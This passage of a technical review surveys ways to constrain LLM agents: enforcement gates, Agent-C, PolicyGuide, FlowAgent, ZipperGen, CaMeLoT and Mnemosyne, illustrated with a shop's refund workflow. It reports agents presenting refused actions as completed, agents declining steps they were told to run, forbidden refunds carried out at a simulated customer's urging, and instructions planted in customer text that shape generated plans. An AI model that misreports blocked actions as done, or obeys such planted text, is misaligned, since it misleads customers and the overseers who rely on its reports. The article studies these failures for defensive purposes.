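In their test, a user gives an agent a project plan, such as buying equipment in ten steps, and then asks for the steps out of order over 44 turns. Midway, the user cancels a step and changes what some others depend on. The agent has to carry out each step once, and only when the steps it depends on are done. It also has to distinguish a passing mention of a finished step from an order to redo it. The agent worked under one of four conditions:

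- **Transcript.** The agent sees only the plan and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist.** It also sees an accurate list of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directives.** Software works out which step the user means and tells the agent what to do, for example that the step is already done.
- **Enforcement.** The agent gets the same directives, and software refuses any action that conflicts with the record.

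A conversation counted as a success only if the agent handled every request correctly. Each figure in the table covers 128 conversations about ten-step projects.

| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

An accurate record often made no difference to what the agent did. In one conversation, the user mentioned a finished step again. The agent wrote that the checklist marked the step as done, but repeated it anyway. The agent's success rate was higher with an unchecked list it kept itself (0.70) than with the accurate one.

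With reasoning switched on, the larger model did much better from the transcript alone, and directives and enforcement no longer differed significantly. Even without reasoning, this model's gap between directives and enforcement depends partly on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues counted a step as repeated even when the agent quoted the step's booking code while declining to repeat it. Under a more lenient rule, the gap was no longer significant.

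The high scores under enforcement follow largely from the design. A program that tries to carry out every request gets a perfect score behind this gate if the gate's record is right. Most of the remaining errors are steps the agent should have carried out but didn't. Ten sets of conversations with Qwen3-235B contained 68 of these. In 35, the software had misread the plan and wrongly blocked the step. In 17, the agent declined to act although the software had told it to, an error that blocking actions can't correct. In the other 16, the agent used a wrong code.

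Refusals can also mislead the user. With the smaller model, the agent's messages made 70 of 86 refused actions look completed. When the gate notified the agent of the refusal in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 refusals. Without such a notice, a refund agent might tell a customer that the money is on its way after the controller has blocked the payment.

### When the gate is wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tried the gate on two existing benchmarks. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4 to 26 percentage points. The agent reached 0.52 when it was shown the same information without enforcement, so enforcement itself added little in this test. But with the gate, no database change that broke a compiled rule went through. The gate made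 no difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such changes.

On PM-Bench, the agent has to recognise from free text when to do something it was asked to do earlier. Qwen3-235B scored 0.77 when shown the record and 0.70 to 0.72 with the gates. Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 from the transcript alone, but 0.55 with a gate that enforced its own judgement of what was due. This gate refused about 22 of the agent's choices per run, 17 of which were right.

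In one benchmark, the gate checks the record to see whether a step has already run. In the other, it uses a model to judge whether a sentence in a story means that a task is now due, and the model can be wrong. An agent may ignore a wrong suggestion, but it can't get past a wrong refusal.

Small errors are enough to cause this. In the project test, a model call identifies the step each request refers to. When another model reworded the requests, the call was still right about 97.7% of the time, or roughly one error per 44-turn conversation. Success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 under enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 under directives, because the agent followed wrong instructions. The transcript and checklist conditions don't use this call, and their results didn't change significantly.

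For refunds, the software can safely enforce conditions that it can check in the shop's records, such as whether an approver has answered "yes" or whether the shop has already refunded the item. But if the software refuses a refund whenever a model doesn't confirm that a kettle is faulty, the shop will turn away honest customers with no way to appeal. It would be better to show the model's judgement to the approver.

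### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the model is producing it. Developers write rules about the order of calls, their arguments and the current contents of the database. In Agent-C's notation, the approval rule for refunds would look roughly like this:

```
before(
  pay(order=o1, amount=a1), True,
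  f:approve(order=o2, amount=a2),
  o1 == o2 && a1 == a2 && output(f) == "yes"
)
```

Before any call to pay, there must have been a call to approve with the same order and amount, and its result must have been "yes". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C does the following:

1. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls made so far.
2. It translates the list and the rules into a logical formula.
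3. It asks a solver, a program that decides whether such a formula can be true, whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules.
4. If so, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.

With open models, Agent-C can back up to the start of the rejected call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message in place of a call.

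Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the run within the rules, and that every run that ends normally satisfies them. Like the proof about the refund graph, this holds for any model. It requires that nothing else changes the database while Agent-C is checking, so two simultaneous refund runs could still interfere. It also covers only the rules as written. The rule above requires a matching "yes" at some earlier point, so one "yes" would allow any number of identical payments.

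Agent-C also has rules of the form "after X, Y must follow", which it can't enforce just by refusing actions. If the model stops before doing Y, Agent-C ends the run with an error, because it can detect the missing action but can't supply it.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The table shows results for the 115 retail tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

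| Model | Setup | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | no restrictions | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec, an earlier rule checker | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no restrictions | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

The proof predicts the perfect scores for following the policy. The gain in completed tasks is more informative, because a system that refused everything would also break no rules. However, Agent-C completed fewer tasks than AgentSpec in one of their six comparisons (35.8% against 38.7%, for Qwen3-32B on airline tasks).

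The gain was modest with stronger models. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports in its conference abstract that task completion across both areas rose from 66.1% to 69.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% with GPT-5. The effect on deliberate abuse was larger. In 17 retail tasks where a simulated customer sought something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully carried out the harmful action in 29% of runs without restrictions and in none with Agent-C. The checks made ordinary tasks about 44% slower with Qwen3-32B.

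### PolicyGuide

Restricting only the consequential actions is not always enough to keep an agent within a procedure. Kang and colleagues prove that checks on certain actions are enough only if every possible first departure from the procedure is one of those actions. "No payment before approval" meets this condition, because the only way to break it is to pay. Telephone support procedures often don't, because an agent can depart from them without changing any data, for example by telling a customer to reset a phone before finding out what is wrong.

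Their system, PolicyGuide, therefore follows the whole conversation. It uses the frozen policy graph described earlier, but the graph doesn't run the agent. Before the agent answers each customer message, a second model, the verifier, starts from the last recorded position in the graph. It moves from node to node, checking the conversation and the tool results, until it reaches an unmet requirement. It then tells the agent what to do, such as confirm the customer's identity. Ordinary code, rather than the verifier, keeps track of the position.

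Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks only calls that change data. All three setups used GPT 5.4 and ran each τ²-bench task four times. The table shows their Pass^4 scores.

| Area | Agent alone | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

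The results fit the theorem. Checking only data changes brought most of the benefit for airline tasks but hardly any for telecom tasks, where the order of diagnosis and instruction matters. The differences in retail were too small to be significant.

On 40 of the telecom tasks, Kang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn. The full system reached 67.5%. A verifier with the written policy but no graph reached 35%, and an agent with the graph in its prompt but no verifier reached 32.5%, compared with 25% for the agent alone. In retail, putting the graph in the prompt lowered the score from 57.5% to 35%. This is some evidence that the advantage of graph systems such as STAGE doesn't come only from a well-prepared graph, though here a second model, rather than code, tracked the steps.

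PolicyGuide makes policy violations less likely but, as Kang and colleagues state, does not guarantee their prevention. The verifier is a model that can misjudge whether the agent has met a requirement, and most of its messages are only advice. The software intercepts the first unauthorised change to the data after each customer message but lets later ones through until the customer writes again, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately repeats the call will succeed. In tests with customers who lied about their eligibility, 8.7% of attacks worked, compared with 20% without PolicyGuide.

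The verifier costs about 40 cents per conversation. A shop could use it to guide the conversation and have a controller block every unapproved payment before it reaches the payment service.

### FlowAgent and requests outside the workflow

Customers rarely keep to a procedure. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways they depart from it: they change what they want, they skip or go back a step, or they don't answer the question. A graph would need many extra edges to handle each of these at every step.

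FlowAgent gives the model the procedure as a mixture of plain language and code, and the model chooses each action. The developer also lists which steps must come before each tool call. For example, before the agent can book a hospital appointment, it must check the hospital, the department and the free slots, in that order. Answering an unrelated question has no required earlier steps, so the agent can do it at any time and then return to the booking.

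Software applies the list twice. Before the model decides, the software shows it which steps aren't available yet. After the model decides, the software rejects the action if the steps required before it haven't been done, and has the model try again.

Shi and colleagues used conversations with simulated customers to compare FlowAgent with agents that had the procedure only in their prompt. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o on three sets of procedures. "Best prompt" is the highest score among three ways of writing the procedure.

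| Procedures | Ordinary requests, best prompt | Ordinary requests, FlowAgent | Requests outside the workflow, best prompt | Requests outside the workflow, FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

FlowAgent nearly doubled the success rate when customers left the procedure. Its success rate still fell by more than half on all three sets in these conversations, a decline that Shi and colleagues describe as slight. Both models in the study are long out of date, so current ones would probably do better with either method. The study doesn't compare FlowAgent with a fixed graph, so it doesn't show how much more flexible FlowAgent is.

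A separate test used requests outside the workflow. On the in-house procedures, success fell from 57.3% to 55.7% without the rejections and to 43.8% when the advice before each decision was also removed, so the advice seems to have mattered more. On SGD, the rejections mattered more. Kang and colleagues later converted their telecom graph into FlowAgent's format and ran it with GPT 5.4. FlowAgent reached a Pass^4 of 35%, compared with 67.5% for PolicyGuide.

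FlowAgent can guarantee the order of its tool calls because code rejects actions that come too early, although Shi and colleagues don't prove this guarantee. But like the coverage check on a graph, the list of prerequisites requires only that a step has run, whatever its result. It would allow a payment even after the approver had answered "no", and the only safeguard would be the procedure in the prompt.

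## Letting a model write the graph and checking it before it runs

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived in a crushed parcel. The refund graph has no steps for requesting a photo or claiming the money back from the courier. The shop could have a model write a graph for this request, check it, and then run it like any other, instead of giving an agent more freedom during the run. The guarantees the shop can still make depend on how much of the graph the model may decide.

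### Selecting, assembling and writing

The model has the least freedom when it only picks a graph from a collection that people have approved and fills in the parameters. Agents can do this with the approved workflows in GraphFlow, the system by Morris and colleagues. Every proof about a graph still holds if it covers all the parameter values the model may supply. If a graph skips approval for small refunds, for example, the model must not set the limit that defines "small". The model can still pick the wrong graph, such as the refund graph for a customer who wants an exchange. It can also launch the same graph twice, so a limit of one payment per run would allow two payments.

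A model that assembles graphs from approved parts has more freedom. Each part keeps its guarantees about what happens inside it, but software has to check how the parts fit together. If approve and pay are separate parts, the model can put them in the wrong order or leave out approve. The shop could instead combine them into one part that requests approval, checks for a "yes" and then pays. If no other part can reach the payment service, no graph the model assembles can pay without requesting approval first, but the model also can't add anything between the approval and the payment.

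A model can also write a new graph with its own steps, conditions and loops. The shop then has only the guarantees that the graph's language provides and those that a checker establishes for that graph.

| Guarantee | Model selects a graph | Model assembles approved parts | Model writes a new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| no run gets stuck | holds | holds in a suitable language, otherwise needs a check | holds in a suitable language, otherwise needs a check |
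| no payment without approval | holds | holds if one part contains both steps, otherwise needs a check | needs a check |
| limit on steps | holds for each launch | needs a new calculation | needs a new calculation |
| the graph suits the request | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |

ZipperGen, the system by Bollig and colleagues, lets developers choose a point between the last two columns. By default, its runtime planner can only arrange supplied actions in a sequence without branches or loops. Developers can also allow conditions, loops, and new actions that call a model or compute a value. The generated workflow can't read the variables of the workflow that requested it, and it returns a single result. A supplied action can still change something outside the workflow, so a developer who includes `pay` in the list has to control when the planner may use it.

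### Why the approval rule needs its own check

ZipperGen doesn't have to search a generated workflow for deadlocks, because projection keeps every well-typed workflow free of them, whoever wrote it. But the language can't guarantee that a workflow gets approval before it pays. A workflow that consists only of the action `pay` is well-typed and free of deadlocks, yet it pays without approval. Whether a graph obeys the approval rule depends on its actions and their order, so software has to check each new graph.

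The model must not be able to edit that rule, or it could weaken the rule to pass the check. The shop also has to control which actions can affect the outside world. If the model could define an action called `goodwill_credit` that contacts the payment service, a rule about `pay` would not cover it. ZipperGen's planner may define only model calls and functions without side effects, but someone still has to check that those functions have none.

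ZipperGen's planner receives the actual values of its inputs. If one of these is the customer's message, an instruction planted in it can influence which steps the graph contains. That wasn't possible with the original refund graph.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, translates a model's plan into a finite-state machine, which a model checker tests against the policies before any tool runs. The checker could decide 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool-call policies from the plan alone. The other six depend on facts that emerge only during the run, such as who can read a shared file, so the system still needs runtime checks.

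In one example, an agent investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. When a user told Claude Haiku 4.5 to skip the approval because time was short, the checker rejected the resulting plan.

However, the approval rule in this example requires only that the plan has *requested* approval. The plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example requests approval and then isolates the computer without checking the answer. A refusal has no effect unless the request step itself halts the plan. Another of their rules requires every path to isolate the computer, so a plan that didn't isolate it after a refusal would fail the check. A model that repaired its plan to satisfy both rules would therefore have to isolate the computer even after a refusal.

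### A refund for a damaged parcel

For the crushed parcel, suppose the shop supplies its usual steps and two new ones. Photo asks the customer for a picture, and claim files a claim with the courier. The model can read the following rules but can't change them:

- No payment may happen before the approver answers "yes".
- Whatever a step needs must be available when it starts.
- At least one path must lead to a payment.

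The last rule excludes graphs that are safe only because they never pay anybody. The model's first draft looks like this:

| Step | Where the run goes next |
|---|---|
| authenticate | extract |
| extract | photo |
| photo | assess |
| assess (model) | pay if "destroyed", propose if "damaged", reply if "intact" |
| propose | approve |
| approve | pay if "yes", reply if "no" |
| pay | claim |
| claim | reply |

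The shortcut for destroyed items looks reasonable, since the shop will refund the full price and nobody needs to propose an amount. But it also skips the approver. The checker searches the graph together with the automaton for the approval rule, as in the earlier section on approval, and reports the first fault it finds:

(authenticate, waiting) → (extract, waiting) → (photo, waiting) → (assess, waiting) → (pay, waiting) → violated

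Software turns this path into feedback for the model. In CaMeLoT, the feedback contains the violated rule, a simplified description of the path and general instructions for repairs. Here it would show that the answer "destroyed" leads to a payment without a "yes".

In the second draft, "destroyed" leads to the approve step. This satisfies the approval rule but breaks the second rule, because the approver needs to see an amount and only the propose step supplies it. The third draft adds a step between assess and approve in which code looks up the full price. Because a repair can break a rule that an earlier draft satisfied, the checker tests all the rules again. It accepts the graph. The longest path has nine steps and four model calls, and these numbers become the engine's limits.

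An accepted graph can still do the wrong thing. Bollig and colleagues had six models write ZipperGen workflows for an arithmetic problem with an unusual rule that makes the whole result zero if a denominator is zero. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run, and received the error messages for its rejected drafts.

| Model | Accepted at the first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Accepted and correct |
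|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |

The other three models, all small, never produced an acceptable workflow. GPT-4.1 mini always did, but only after seeing the error messages. All 28 accepted workflows ran to the end, but six gave −10 instead of 0 because they applied the unusual rule only to the division. These models are old and the test is tiny, but the same kind of error could occur in a refund graph that passes every check.

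### Complete workflows against step-by-step action

A model that writes a whole graph in advance has to plan for things an unconstrained agent can discover as it works. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss of accuracy. The researchers, from the University of North Carolina and the automation company Workato, built 650 test procedures from real company workflows, then created 3,220 variants with different inputs, branches and errors.

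In one setting, the model wrote a complete workflow for each procedure before seeing any inputs, and software ran it on all the variants without calling the model again. In the other, the model chose one action at a time and saw each result. Half of the main score measures whether a run followed the prescribed procedure, and half whether it made the right changes to the data.

| Model | Complete workflow | Step by step | Gap in points |
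|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.11% | 50.78% | 40.67 |
| GPT-4o | 28.09% | 50.12% | 22.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Thinking | 51.76% | 66.88% | 15.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.88% | 68.41% | 8.53 |

Step-by-step action was more accurate with every model. The accuracy gap was 79% smaller for Claude Opus 5 Thinking than for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but newer models did not always have smaller gaps. GLM-5.2's gap was 42.93 points, larger than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

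The progress also looks smaller on a stricter measure, which counts a run only if both its changes to the data and its final output are correct. On this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.32% with complete workflows and 30.06% step by step, while Claude Opus 5 Thinking scored 32.33% and 55.31%. The score for complete workflows rose by 28 points, but the gap between the two methods only narrowed from about 26 points to 23.

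Longer procedures were harder to write in advance. Averaged over 31 models, the gap on the main score was 26.3 points for procedures with one or two tool calls and 38.3 points for those with six or more. Step-by-step accuracy hardly changed with length.

Across three models, acting step by step took an average of 23.2 times as many model calls as writing complete workflows. Much of this difference comes from reuse, because each workflow served about five variants. If the model wrote a new workflow for every variant, the ratio would be about 4.7.

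Claude Opus 5 Thinking used an estimated 1,407 output tokens to write one workflow and 403 to handle one variant step by step. Writing a workflow therefore takes fewer output tokens in total if it is used for at least four cases. A shop that sees many crushed parcels could have someone review the new graph and add it to the approved collection, so the model only has to select it next time.

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to improve complete workflows:

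| Method | Models tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| building the workflow one step at a time, with a validator checking each addition | 6 | 9.98 |
| revising the workflow after seeing it run, three times | 8 | 6.18 |
| training on 3,000 other workflows | 5 | 12.18 |

The effect of incremental construction ranged from a gain of 24.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B to a loss of 6.9 for Qwen3-4B. Revision helped almost as much (6.13 points) on variants the models had not seen run, so the revisions had improved the workflows in general.

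Most of the benefit of revision didn't require running the workflow. In three models examined more closely, 92.6% of the gain came from turning invalid workflows into valid ones. Typically, a tool call had the wrong kind of argument, or a step referred to a result that didn't exist. When the models saw only the errors a validator can find before a run, they still achieved about three quarters of the gain. This is good evidence for checking a generated graph and returning the errors to the model, though the validator looked for malformed workflows, not missing approvals.

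The three methods were not tested on the GPT or Claude models, so it is unclear how far they would narrow the gap for the strongest models. The complete workflows also had no slots for a model to fill during the run. The damaged-parcel graph has such slots, so it can respond to what a customer writes in ways these workflows could not.

### When reality departs from the plan

Suppose the courier has already taken the crushed parcel away, so the customer can't send a photo. The accepted graph has no other way to assess the damage. A model could write a new graph for the rest of the case, but the shop would then need to know which graph governed each action.

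Wei proposes a design for this called Graph Harness. Once a plan passes validation, its steps and edges are fixed. Changing them requires a new version with its own number, and the log records which version each action belongs to. To enforce the order of repairs described earlier, the software records which repairs it has tried on each failed step. It refuses a new plan until it has retried each failed step and then tried changing a setting.

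This order prevents a model from replanning after every small error, but it can also waste attempts. For example, if the parcel is gone, asking the customer for the photo again or rewording the request won't help.

The design is untested, and the other evidence for it is limited. Wei reviewed 70 open-source agent projects and saw endless recovery attempts in three of four graph-based systems, but in none of seven built as state machines. He did not measure this formally and warns that other reviewers might classify the projects differently. The comparison also doesn't cover unchangeable plan versions.

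### Checking a new version against what has already happened

Each new version of the graph needs its own check. The check can't assume the case is just starting, because relevant actions may already have happened. For example, if the policy allows one payment per case, after a "yes", the "yes" or the payment may have come before the graph changed.

| What has happened so far | Steps in the new version | Result if checked alone | Result if checked with the history |
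|---|---|---|---|
| the approver said "yes", the shop paid, and the claim failed | approve, pay, claim, reply | passes | fails, because the shop would pay twice |
| the approver said "yes" to £30, and the shop hasn't paid yet | pay £30, reply | fails | passes |

To get both cases right, the software starts the rule's automaton in the state the run has reached. If a payment request has gone out but no response has come back, the automaton has to treat the payment as made.

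*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) describes a system that checks every repair against the current state and the record of past actions. In one example, a father is supposed to collect Grandma on the way from the airport to Thanksgiving dinner, but his flight is delayed. A model writes a new schedule for the afternoon that relies on driving times from before the rush hour and has nobody collecting Grandma. The system rejects it because the driving times are impossible and because a new plan can't silently drop an existing commitment. The refund procedure needs the same protection, since a new version written after the payment might leave out the reply.

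Mnemosyne also prevents a repair from hiding the problem that triggered it. If the courier's system reports that a claim has failed, a new plan could simply delete the report. Mnemosyne keeps the report unless a check confirms that the repair has solved the problem.

In a small trial, four language models proposed 40 repairs to plans already under way. The system accepted 24 and rejected 16, four of them explicitly on safety grounds. It accepted no change that broke the rules, as its design guarantees, but Chang and Geng state that it can't catch a hazard the rules don't cover.

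Replanning also gives planted instructions another way to influence the graph, because a new version usually depends on what the earlier steps found, which may include text from a customer or a courier. The checker will still reject a payment without approval, but it will accept an unnecessary step that breaks no rule.

### Budgets that outlast a plan

Repeated replanning can also remove the limit on the total number of actions. If version *i* allows at most *Lᵢ* steps, a case can take up to

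*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃ + …

steps. Each term is finite, but the sum has no limit if the model may keep writing new versions. Wei's proof that a run ends covers a single valid graph, so it doesn't rule this out. Chang and Geng allow at most *K* rounds of repair per failure, which gives at most *F* × *K* rounds for *F* failures. This limits the work per failure, but the total still grows with the number of failures, and a customer who keeps changing the story can cause more of them.

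Setting the budget per case instead of per graph version fixes this. For example, the shop could allow 30 model calls per case, including the calls that write and repair graphs.

| Event | Model calls used | Model calls left |
|---|---|---|
| the model writes three drafts of version 1 | 3 | 27 |
| version 1 runs until the customer can't send a photo | 1 | 26 |
| the model writes two drafts of version 2 | 2 | 24 |

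The software now accepts version 2 only if its longest path needs at most 24 model calls. No new version raises the number of calls left, and every call lowers it by one, so the case can't use more than 30 calls however often the model replans. Calls that write drafts have to count toward the limit, because otherwise the model could write new versions forever without running any of them. The limit also bounds the steps that code carries out. Writing a version takes at least one call, so there can be at most 30 versions, and if each can have at most 20 steps, the case takes at most 600. A separate count of steps would give a tighter limit.

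Other counts need to carry over too. If each version had its own limit of three questions, the shop could ask a customer three more after every new plan. If the remaining budget is too small for any acceptable version, the case goes to a member of staff with a record of what the shop has already asked, approved and paid.
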